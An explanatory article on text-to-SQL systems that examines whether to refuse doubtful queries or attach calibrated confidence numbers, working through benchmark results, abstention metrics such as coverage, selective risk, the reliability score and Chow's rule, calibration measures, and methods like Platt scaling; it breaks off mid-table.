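# Refusal or a confidence number: how text-to-SQL systems warn enterprise users about doubtful queries

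## Wrong queries that look right, and two ways to warn the user

Text-to-SQL systems translate questions in ordinary language into SQL, the language used to query relational databases. Companies use them so that staff who don't know SQL can get figures from company data. In current systems, a large language model writes the query. It sometimes writes a wrong one, which usually still returns a result, such as a count, a total or a list of names. There are two main ways to warn the user. The system can refuse to answer when its confidence is low, or it can always answer and attach a probability that the query is correct.

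Such a system takes two inputs. One is the question. The other is the schema, meaning the tables and columns of the database and the links between them. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, give a small example with a single table called Orders:

| Column | What it holds |
|---|---|
| order_id | A unique number for each order |
| customer_id | The customer's number |
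| order_date | The date of the order |
| year | The year, taken from order_date |
| amount | The total sum of money |

The question is "How many orders were placed in 2023?" and the correct query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

The model has to turn "how many" into COUNT(\*), which counts rows, and "in 2023" into the condition after WHERE. The database then runs the query as written.

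Nothing in this procedure checks that a column holds what its name suggests. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), which audits the confidence score in a commercial analytics system, gives an illustrative example modelled on cases from practice. Someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows whose location column names that state, and the database returns 2. The true answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago, and the state now appears only in the prefix of each site's identifier. The query produces no error message, because the column exists and the count is right for the rows that match.

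Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, call failures of this kind deceptive because the data looks plausible enough for the user to accept it and act on it. Such failures are common. Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, tested four methods on 621 questions about private data warehouses, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Even when given the right tables, the model wrote queries that ran but returned a wrong result for 49% to 64% of the questions, depending on the method. Syntax errors, which a user at least notices, accounted for 3% to 22%. When the methods had to find the tables themselves, accuracy fell, and the share of questions with silent wrong results dropped to between 18% and 39% only because more queries failed in other ways.

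How much harm a silent error does depends on who receives the figure. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, starts with a regional sales manager who wants to know which store in her city sold the most of a product last week. She cannot read SQL, so she cannot tell a wrong figure from a right one. Wu considers the errors tolerable where an analyst reads the query before trusting it, but the site-count example suggests a limit, because its query looks correct. The analyst would also have to know that the location column had fallen out of use, and in the example it was the people who maintain the data who knew this. A software agent that acts on the figure, for instance by reordering parts, is in Wu's view in the same position as the manager, but with less recourse.

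Higher accuracy alone does not solve this. Wu objects that a system that is right 85% of the time doesn't show which answers are right, so a company that uses it in place of an analyst still can't tell which answers to trust.

### How accurate the systems are now

Researchers usually count a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query written by a person. By that measure, when the paper *Spider 2.0* introduced a benchmark of enterprise tasks, an agent solved 21.3% of them, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider, a 2018 benchmark with tidy academic databases. Much of the gap comes from the scale of the enterprise tasks. According to the project's site, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a solution can run to over 100 lines of SQL.

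That result is long out of date. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) reproduces the May 2026 leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 tasks that only involve writing queries. The top system scored 96.70%, and three others scored above 93%.

A company that buys a text-to-SQL product should not expect those figures on its own data. QUVI, one of the leading systems, scored 94.15% with the help of a semantic layer, which *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes as a set of definitions for each database covering its measures, metrics and table joins. Somebody has to supply the equivalent for every new warehouse. XLANG Lab's own general-purpose agent, with the older model Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 25.78%. Leaderboard success also transfers poorly. Three systems that scored 63% to 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored only 27% to 37%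 on DevRev, the enterprise benchmark that *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture* introduces. The two benchmarks measure accuracy differently, so the size of the drop is approximate.

The lowest scores come from BEAVER, the benchmark of private warehouses from which Akbaş and colleagues drew their 621 questions. It covers more than 800 tables, and many of its questions come from real query logs. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) reports that the best agentic systems, using GPT-5.2, reach 10.8% accuracy on the current release. Hints that point to the right parts of the schema roughly double that. Newer models are now available and would probably do better, but the gap to full accuracy is large.

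BIRD lies in between. Its project page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists 12,751 questions over 95 databases with deliberately uncleaned data, and a human score of 92.96% from data engineers and database students. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that the top leaderboard score was 82% in August 2026, and that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s. Their own model, ReViSQL-K2.6, exceeded the human score on an expert-verified test set. It wrote 16 queries for each question and chose one from the largest group that returned the same result. BIRD is easier than office use in one respect, because its questions come with written hints about business rules and coded values that a sales manager would not think to type.

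All these percentages measure agreement with reference answers that are often wrong. Jin, Choi and colleagues found error rates of 52.8% in BIRD and 66.1% in Spider 2.0-Snow. The benchmarks also assume that the database can answer every question, but *BADGER* (2026) points out that real business questions are compound, ambiguous and sometimes unanswerable.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A question is unanswerable if no query over the database can answer it. Suppose a user of the Orders table asks how many 2023 orders were returned. The table has no column for returns. A model may still write a query, perhaps one that counts orders with a negative amount, and the user will receive a number.

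An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, and each reading leads to a different query. "Who was our best customer in 2023?" could mean the customer with the most orders or the one who spent the most money.

A model can also write a wrong query for a clear question. A user asks how many customers ordered something in 2023, and the model reuses the COUNT(\*) query from above, which counts a customer with five orders five times. The count of sites is another example, because the question was clear and the database held the answer in a place the model did not query.

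The system should refuse an unanswerable question, preferably giving the reason. A very low confidence number would also be accurate, but the user might respond by rephrasing the question, which won't help if the database lacks the necessary column. A clarifying question helps only if the user would accept something else that the database contains.

When a question is ambiguous, one clarifying question can resolve it, whereas a refusal rejects a request that the system could have answered. A confidence number is little better, because if two readings are equally likely, the probability of having picked the right one is about 0.5, however well the model writes SQL. But models have been poor at clarifying requests with users. Dave and colleagues describe BIRD-Interact, a benchmark in which a system has to question a simulated user about ambiguous requests, recover from errors and handle follow-ups.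 In the original study, GPT-5, a model from 2025, completed 8.67% of the tasks in the conversational mode and 17.00% in the mode that gave it more freedom to act.

When the question is clear but the query is wrong, asking the user to clarify won't help. A confidence number is most useful here, either shown to the user or used to trigger a refusal, provided that the mistake leaves some trace. Often it does, because the model writes a different query on each attempt or a second model's output disagrees. The mistake in the count of sites might leave no trace. Venkat and Anjali note that a model can misread a question the same way every time, and that no checker can recover a business definition that is missing from the evidence it is given. Until somebody records that the location column is unused, the system could return the answer 2 with high confidence.

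A system often cannot determine which of the three causes applies. Alrashed and colleagues treat abstention as an alert for both ambiguous requests and failed translations. Abstaining protects the user from a wrong figure, but without an explanation the user does not know whether to rephrase the question, ask a colleague or give up.

### Refusing, or attaching a number

One way to warn the user is abstention, or refusal, in which the system returns no answer. In a form of abstention called deferral, the system passes the question to a person or asks the user to clarify it. The other way is to return every query with a calibrated confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that matches how often queries with that number are correct. For example, about 80% of queries with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

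A system that produces confidence numbers can also refuse to answer, by applying a threshold to them. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026) point out in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* that users can discard queries whose confidence falls below a threshold they choose, or the system can apply a threshold itself and withhold those queries. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) combines the judgments of two models into a probability that the query is correct, then uses that probability to decide which questions to leave unanswered.

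Refusing a query and showing a confidence number differ in how much of the estimate reaches the user. If four queries have confidences of 0.97, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.10 and the threshold is 0.8, a refusing system shows the first two and withholds the other two, without showing how confidence differs within each pair. If users saw the numbers, one who wanted a rough idea of last week's sales might accept the 0.78, while a controller closing the quarter might send even the 0.82 to an analyst. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which differs between these two people, but a refusing system usually has one threshold that a vendor or a data team chose in advance.

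Leaving the threshold to the user has drawbacks. The confidence number has to be calibrated, or the user's threshold will not mean what the user thinks it means. A refusing system doesn't need calibrated scores as long as correct queries tend to score higher than wrong ones, because its designers can then find a workable cut-off by trial on past questions. The user also has to know what to do with a 0.78, and a manager who cannot read SQL has few ways to follow it up. For a software agent, showing a number is nearly the same as refusing, because a programmer must still set a threshold for when the agent may act on it.

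Products can combine the two designs. The system that Venkat and Anjali audited shows an answer if its score is at least 0.80, adds a warning if the score is between 0.60 and 0.80, and withholds the answer if the score is below 0.60. A system can also refuse without estimating whether a query can be trusted. Wu distinguishes statistical abstention, in which a system writes a query and then estimates whether to trust it, from structural abstention, in which the system can express only a fixed set of questions and declines everything else.

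The model's accuracy limits how useful either kind of warning can be. At 10.8% accuracy on BEAVER, about nine queries in ten are wrong, so a system that refuses doubtful queries would hardly ever answer, and a calibrated confidence number would nearly always be low. The top system on the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard gets about one query in thirty wrong. It could attach a confidence of 0.97 to every query and be well calibrated, but the user would not know which queries to check.

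## How refusals and confidence numbers are scored

Researchers score refusals and confidence numbers with different metrics, and the same system can do well on one metric and badly on another. An invented example shows why. A system writes queries for 100 questions, all of which the database can answer, and gives each query one of three confidences:

| Group | Queries | Confidence | Correct | Wrong |
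|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 0.95 | 38 | 2 |
| Middle | 40 | 0.75 | 30 | 10 |
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 6 | 14 |

In total, 74 queries are correct and 26 are wrong. The confidence numbers are perfectly calibrated because 38 of the 40 queries rated 95% are correct, as are 30 of the 40 rated 75% and 6 of the 20 rated 30%. As in the benchmarks, a query counts as correct if its result matches that of a reference query, so a faulty reference query distorts every metric computed from these counts.

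### Coverage and selective risk

A refusing system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Two ratios describe the outcome:

coverage = answers given ÷ questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ answers given

With a threshold of 0.8, the system in the example answers only the high group. Its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is 2/40, or 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds the middle group, which raises coverage to 80% and selective risk to 12/80, or 15%. Without a threshold, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 26%. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and a lower curve is better.

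Each ratio is easy to game alone. A system that answers one easy question correctly and refuses the other 99 has a selective risk of zero, and a system that never refuses has full coverage. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call both extremes inadequate for practical use. If a vendor advertises 95% accuracy on answered questions, a buyer also needs to know what share of questions the product answers.

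Selective risk suits a user who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that it is the wrong basis for comparing systems. Researchers often compare systems by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage and gives very confident errors too much weight. If a system ranks 100 queries from most to least confident, a wrong query in first place adds about seven times as much to the area as a wrong query in fiftieth place. Traub and colleagues instead average generalized risk, also known as marginal risk, which divides wrong answers by all questions, including refused ones. The wrong query in first place then counts about twice as much as the one in fiftieth.

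The difference changed results in their tests on images. On one standard set of photographs, the usual area favoured a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because a few very confident errors, out of 446 in all, had inflated the other method's area. The pictures behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Text-to-SQL benchmarks are at least as exposed to this problem, given how many of their reference queries are wrong. When the reference is wrong, a system could lose more for a correct query that it rightly ranked first than for any other query in the test.

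Papers also use these words differently. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) at one point uses "coverage" to mean the ability to catch wrong queries. At a threshold of 0.8, the example system withholds 24 of its 26 wrong queries, so its coverage would be 92% in that sense and 40% in the usual one.

### The reliability score

Coverage and selective risk don't settle whether it is better to answer 40 questions with 2 errors or 80 questions with 12. That depends on how much harm an error does. The reliability score, RS(c), which Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) introduced in *TrustSQL*, expresses the harm as a penalty c:

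| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | +1 | −c | 0 |
| Unanswerable | impossible | −c | +1 |

RS(c) is the average score over all questions, where the penalty c is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels. Some papers write λ for c, and some multiply the score by 100.

In the example, answering everything at c = 1 earns 74 points and loses 26, for a score of 0.48. At c = 4 the same answers lose 104 points, and the score is −0.30. Refusing some questions changes the scores as follows:

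| Groups answered | Coverage | Selective risk | RS(1) | RS(4) | RS(9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 26% | 0.48 | −0.30 | −1.60 |
| High and middle | 80% | 15% | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| High only | 40% | 5% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| None | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every question is answerable, the score follows directly from the two ratios:

RS(c) = coverage × (1 − (1 + c) × selective risk)

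The score is therefore positive only if selective risk is below 1/(1 + c), which is 50% at c = 1, 20% at c = 4 and 10% at c = 9. For a company that considers a wrong figure four times as bad as a right figure is good, a product that gets more than a fifth of its answers wrong is worse than one that refuses every question.

Ordinary benchmark accuracy on answerable questions is the case c = 0. A wrong answer then scores no lower than a refusal, so guessing can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this kind of grading leads models to answer confidently even when they are unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Text-to-SQL leaderboards that rank systems by execution match have the same flaw, so a team that tunes its system for such a leaderboard has no reason to make it refuse.

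RS has its own loophole, because a system can score points by refusing every question. It earns a point for each unanswerable question and loses nothing on the rest, so its score equals the share of unanswerable questions, whatever the penalty. Half of TrustSQL's questions are unanswerable, so refusing everything scores 0.50 there. On the hospital-records test in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026), it scores 0.03. A score of 0.30 is therefore worse than refusing everything on TrustSQL but much better than refusing everything on the hospital test.

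The share of unanswerable questions also changes the scores of systems that give useful answers. Suppose the example gains 25 unanswerable questions, and the system refuses all of them while still answering only the high group. At c = 4 its score rises from 0.30 to 0.44, although it handles the original 100 questions exactly as before. Refusing everything now scores 0.20, a baseline readers need next to any published RS.

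### Chow's rule

The penalty also determines the best threshold. Let p be the probability that a query is correct, for a question that the database can answer. Answering earns +1 with probability p and −c with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p − c(1 − p).

Refusing earns 0. Answering is at least as good as refusing when

p − c(1 − p) ≥ 0

p(1 + c) ≥ c

p ≥ c/(1 + c).

This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.8 for c = 4 and 0.9 for c = 9. In the example, following the rule gives the highest score at each penalty. At c = 1 the system answers the high and middle groups and scores 0.56. At c = 4 and c = 9 it answers only the high group and scores 0.30 and 0.20.

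Refusing becomes slightly more attractive if the question may be unanswerable. Let ε be the probability that it is unanswerable, and let p now be the probability that the question is answerable and the query correct. Refusing earns +1 with probability ε, so its expected score is ε, and the threshold rises to (c + ε)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.82 instead of 0.80. Song and colleagues used the simple threshold and found that the exact one would have changed their full system's scores by at most 0.01. They had already filtered out most unanswerable questions, which kept ε small.

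The letter c has a different meaning in Chow's original version, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses. There, c is the penalty for refusing when the penalty for an error is 1, and the system answers if p exceeds 1 − c. A refusal penalty of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8, the same as an error penalty of 4 in RS. Putting 0.2 into the RS formula by mistake would give a threshold of 0.17.

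*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reverses the calculation. The evaluator chooses a confidence target t and sets the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t), so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above the target. A target of 0.8 gives a penalty of 4, and a target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3, which the paper misprints as 2. Most companies would probably find this version easier to use, because a finance team can discuss whether 80% certainty is enough for a monthly report but would find it hard to judge whether a wrong figure is four times as bad as a right one is good.

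Evaluators disagree about whether to tell the system the penalty for errors in advance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating it in the instructions, because otherwise no imperfect model can be best at every penalty. A model that refuses often will do well when the penalty is high and poorly when it is low. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests assistants that answer from a company's documents, uses a penalty of 4 and deliberately doesn't tell them, in order to measure how the products behave as sold.

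For text-to-SQL, this matters mostly for systems that can refuse but don't show a confidence number. If a vendor builds the threshold for c = 1 into the example system, it answers the high and middle groups for every customer. For a customer whose penalty is 9, the system then scores −0.40, when it could have scored 0.20 on the same queries. If the system showed its confidence numbers, that customer could apply a threshold of 0.9 instead. RS can therefore score a confidence number too, once someone has chosen a penalty and applied Chow's rule.

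### When the numbers are too high

Chow's rule works only if the confidence is close to the real probability that the query is correct. Suppose the system writes the same 100 queries but reports 0.99 for the high group, 0.90 for the middle group and 0.60 for the low group. All three numbers are too high, but their order is still right. At c = 1 every query now clears the threshold of 0.5, and the score falls from 0.56 to 0.48. At c = 4 the middle group clears 0.8, and the score falls from 0.30 to 0.20. At c = 9 the middle group just reaches 0.9, and the score falls from 0.20 to −0.40.

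Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system has estimated its confidence from data, which is always the case in text-to-SQL. A vendor can get around this by testing different thresholds on past questions. In the example, any threshold above 0.90 and up to 0.99 restores the score of 0.30 at c = 4. A user who sees "0.90" beside a query has no past questions to test against and will read the number as a 90% chance that the query is correct.

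### Calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how closely confidence numbers match accuracy. An evaluator sorts the queries into bins by confidence, then plots the share of correct queries in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Perfectly calibrated numbers lie on the diagonal, as the original three do. The inflated numbers lie below it, because only 95% of the queries at 0.99 are correct, 75% of those at 0.90 and 30% of those at 0.60. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent very few queries.

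Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (queries in bin ÷ all queries) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the original numbers, ECE is 0. For the inflated ones, it is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.136, so a user who trusts these numbers is off by almost 14 percentage points on average. The average obscures the 30-point gap in the low group. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests also checking the largest gap in any bin, the maximum calibration error, in risk-averse applications.

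ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, and the effect can be large. Suppose the example system swaps two of its confidence numbers, giving 0.75 to the high group and 0.95 to the middle group. With ten bins of equal width, which *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used in an early definition of ECE, each group has its own bin. Two of the gaps are 0.20, and ECE is 0.16. With only two bins, split at 0.5, the high and middle groups share a bin. Their average confidence and joint accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is 0, even though the system gives higher confidence to the less accurate group.

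Bins can also hold equal numbers of queries instead of covering equal ranges of confidence, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes. This choice matters for language models because their confidences tend to bunch near 1. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own queries and stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 99% of them. Ten bins of equal width would put most of those queries in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty.

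Chance also adds error. The low group contains 20 queries, each with a 30% chance of being correct. Another 20 such queries might easily include 4 or 8 correct ones instead of 6, and either result would show a gap of 0.10 even though the confidence is exactly right. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls ECE "estimated calibration error" because evaluators compute it from a sample. On a benchmark with a few hundred questions, small differences in ECE between two methods may be due to chance.

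The most serious weakness of ECE is that it can be 0 even when the confidence number cannot separate right queries from wrong ones. Suppose the system gives every query a confidence of 0.74. Since 74 of the 100 queries are correct, ECE is 0 under any binning. But because every query has the same confidence, under Chow's rule the system answers every question at c = 1 and none at c = 4.

### The Brier score

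The Brier score compares each confidence with what happened to that query, so it needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct query and 0 for a wrong one

Lower is better. The score is 0.136 for the original numbers, 0.164 for the inflated ones and 0.192 for the constant 0.74. (That 0.136 is also the ECE of the inflated numbers is a coincidence.)

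An honest number always gets the best expected score. If a query is correct with probability q and the system reports r, the expected squared difference is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The last term is zero only when r equals q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the score worse. In the example, overstating confidence raises the score by 0.028, from 0.136 to 0.164. Giving every query the same number raises it by 0.056, to 0.192. Because both faults raise the Brier score, a single published figure doesn't show which one a system has. Traub and colleagues consider this a drawback for judging refusals, where only the ranking matters if the evaluator looks at all thresholds.

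Brier scores are comparable only between methods that rate the same queries, because the term q(1 − q) depends on how likely those queries are to be correct. It is largest when a query has an even chance of being correct and small when the outcome is nearly certain either way. A system that is right 10.8% of the time, like the best agents on the BEAVER warehouse benchmark, could give every query a confidence of 0.108 and get a Brier score of 0.096. That looks better than the example system's 0.136, even though the example system is right 74% of the time and can distinguish its correct queries from its incorrect ones.

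Somov and Tutubalina compare text-to-SQL models by Brier score because they find it easier to interpret than ECE. Their formula omits the division by the number of queries, but their reported scores, between about 0.1 and 0.24, are clearly averages. Since the models write different queries and differ in accuracy, any gap between their scores may partly reflect accuracy rather than the quality of the confidence numbers.

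### AUROC

AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct query has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(correct query scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

The example has 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs of a correct and a wrong query. The correct query has the higher confidence in 1,332 pairs, and the two tie in 460. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,332 + 230)/1,924, or 0.81. The inflated numbers have the same AUROC because they keep the groups in the same order. If every query gets a confidence of 0.74, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

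A method can rank queries well and still be poorly calibrated. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, GPT-4o acted as an LLM judge, a model that estimates whether a given query answers the question. Its raw estimates ranked queries better than agreement between repeated samples did (AUROC 0.770 against 0.675), but they were less well calibrated (ECE 0.319 against 0.212). The judge is still the better starting point, because a developer with enough labelled questions can correct estimates that are consistently too high, while a correction that keeps the queries in the same order can't improve a poor ranking.

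AUROC does not depend on how many queries are wrong. If the example contained ten copies of every wrong query, AUROC would still be 0.81, but accuracy would fall from 74% to 22%. The share of wrong queries in the high group would rise from 5% to 34%. A company that chose a product by AUROC could therefore get one whose high-confidence answers are wrong a third of the time.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) favours AUROC over risk-coverage curves because a more accurate model gets a lower curve even if it is no better at detecting its own errors. Traub and colleagues object that a metric for systems that can refuse should take accuracy into account, since avoiding an error is as good as catching it. AUROC is better for comparing two confidence methods on the same queries. A company deciding which system to buy should look at coverage and selective risk, because it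 needs few wrong answers to reach its staff, whether the system avoids errors or catches them.

Easy errors can also inflate AUROC. Suppose the example included 26 more queries that fail with an error message, and the system gave them all a confidence of 0. Counting them as wrong raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91, although the system is no better at spotting the silent errors that a user would miss. Unanswerable questions can have the same effect if they are obviously off topic. AUROC is most informative when it covers only queries that ran and returned a result.

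### Three sets of numbers for the same queries

The metrics disagree about which of the three sets of confidence numbers is best after the original one:

| | Original: 0.95, 0.75, 0.30 | Inflated: 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 | Constant: 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.136 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.136 | 0.164 | 0.192 |
| RS(1) with Chow's rule | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| RS(4) with Chow's rule | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
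| RS(9) with Chow's rule | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0 |

The constant number scores as well as the original on ECE and better than the inflated numbers, but the inflated numbers score better than the constant on AUROC and the Brier score. If a company applies Chow's rule without correcting the numbers, the penalty determines which are more useful. At c = 4, the inflated numbers are more useful because the system still refuses the low group. At c = 9, they do real damage, while the constant avoids harm by making the system refuse everything.

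A large calibration error can also be harmless for a system that refuses. Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a number falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. Suppose the system reports 0.81, 0.51 and 0.05 for its three groups. ECE is about 0.20, worse than for the inflated numbers, but at c = 1 and c = 4 every group falls on the right side of the threshold, so the system still scores the full 0.56 and 0.30. The same numbers would mislead a user, who would see 0.51 beside a query from the middle group and think it about as likely to be wrong as right, although three in four of those queries are correct.

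## Turning a model's own probabilities into a calibrated confidence

A language model writes a query in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword or part of a column name. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens it picks are a convenient starting point for a confidence number because the model already computes them. A developer combines them into one raw score for the whole query, then corrects that score using past queries that people have marked as right or wrong.

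### From tokens to a raw score

The four common ways to combine token probabilities give very different results for two invented queries. One query has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.40. The other has 200 tokens, all with a probability of 0.99.

| Raw score | 20 tokens, one doubtful | 200 tokens, none doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.99 |
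| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The product is the probability that the model writes exactly this query. It shrinks with every token, so a long query gets a low score even if the model was nearly certain at each step. The means don't shrink with length, but they can stay high when the model is very unsure of an important token. If the doubtful token in the short query is the column name after WHERE, the whole query depends on it, but the arithmetic mean is still 0.96.

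In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) point out that averaging token probabilities is particularly likely to hide a doubtful token in programs, where syntax makes many tokens easy to predict, such as the SELECT that begins most SQL queries. They preferred to use the minimum token probability. On a benchmark of requests to a digital assistant, the minimum gave T5-large an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, against 0.18 for the mean.

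### Why the raw score is wrong

The tokens' probabilities are usually too high. Guo and colleagues, who studied image and document classifiers, give one reason. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, further training still improves its score by making it more certain. Language models also go through post-training, in which developers teach them to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in this stage often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which used 22,267 factual questions, post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 0.018 to 0.262.

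Another problem with the product is that it measures the probability of the query's exact text rather than the probability that the query is correct. For example, a query can count the orders in 2023 with `COUNT(*)` or `COUNT(order_id)`. If the model splits its probability about evenly between the two versions, each gets a product of at most about 0.5, even though both return the right figure.

The raw score can be too high or too low, depending on how the developer combines the token probabilities. In *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024) used the open model Llama 3.1 70B to score queries from two other models, whose average accuracy was 68% on Spider and 31% on BIRD. The product of the token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.68 on Spider and 0.31 on BIRD. These figures match the accuracies, as happens when nearly every score is close to 0.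 The arithmetic mean had an ECE of only 0.05 on Spider but 0.45 on BIRD, where the scores were far too high, so neither raw score is fit to show to users without adjustment.

### Three ways to correct the score

The most widely used correction is Platt scaling. It converts the raw score s to a scale without upper or lower limits, stretches and shifts it there, and converts it back to a number between 0 and 1:

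corrected score = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁ × logit(s))

where logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)) and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The developer uses ordinary logistic regression to find the two weights that make the labels of the past queries most likely. The model stays the same. The past queries must be held out of the model's training, or its scores for them will look better than its scores for new questions.

Temperature scaling is simpler because it fixes w₀ at 0 and fits only w₁, which equals 1/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5.

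Isotonic regression sorts the past queries by raw score and fits a series of steps that never go down, instead of a curve with a set formula. It chooses the steps with the smallest squared error. If a group with a higher raw score has a smaller share of correct queries than the group below it, the method merges the two. For instance, if 16 of 20 queries at 0.88 are correct but only 14 of 20 at 0.92, all 40 get a corrected score of 30/40, or 0.75.

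The inflated confidence numbers from the previous section can illustrate all three methods. Suppose the 100 queries are past questions with labels. Maximum-likelihood fitting gives a temperature of 1.8 for temperature scaling, and w₀ = −1.09 and w₁ = 0.93 for Platt scaling.

| Group | Queries | Raw score | Share correct | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
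| Middle | 40 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Low | 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A new query with a raw score of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20. Platt scaling turns this into −1.09 + 0.93 × 2.20 = 0.96, and the sigmoid of that gives a calibrated confidence of 0.72. If new questions resemble the old ones, the system can now apply Chow's rule safely. At a penalty of 9, it needs a confidence of 0.9 to answer, so it refuses the middle group, and its reliability score rises from −0.40 to 0.20.

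Temperature scaling fails on the low group. It can pull 0.60 towards 0.5 but never past it, so at a penalty of 1 the system still answers questions that it gets wrong 70% of the time. Isotonic regression fits the table perfectly because it copies whatever the sample shows, including any chance variation. If chance had made 9 of the 20 low queries correct instead of 6, it would have given the whole group 0.45. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found the same weaknesses outside text-to-SQL. Isotonic regression was unstable on small calibration sets and temperature scaling did worst overall, while Platt scaling did best.

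### Rescaling against asking the model

An alternative to rescaling is to ask a model whether the query is right. Ramachandran and Sarawagi compared the two approaches on 1,034 Spider questions and 1,534 BIRD questions, covering 31 databases. GPT-4 and CodeS, an open model for SQL, generated the queries.

Some methods combined token probabilities in the four ways above, using four open models as scorers. In the self-check, a model was given the query and chose between "correct" and "incorrect", and its probability for "correct" was the score. In another version, the model stated a probability in words. The researchers then corrected every score with Platt scaling and isotonic regression. They split the databases into five groups, fitted each correction on one group and tested it on the other four.

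| Method | AUROC, Spider | AUROC, BIRD | Brier, Spider | Brier, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, Llama 8B | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.185 | 0.189 |
| Self-check, Llama 8B | 0.489 | 0.588 | 0.237 | 0.222 |
| Product, Llama 70B | 0.797 | 0.747 | 0.184 | 0.191 |
| Self-check, Llama 70B | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| Self-check, GPT-4 | 0.701 | 0.707 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| Stated probability, GPT-4 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.220 | 0.214 |

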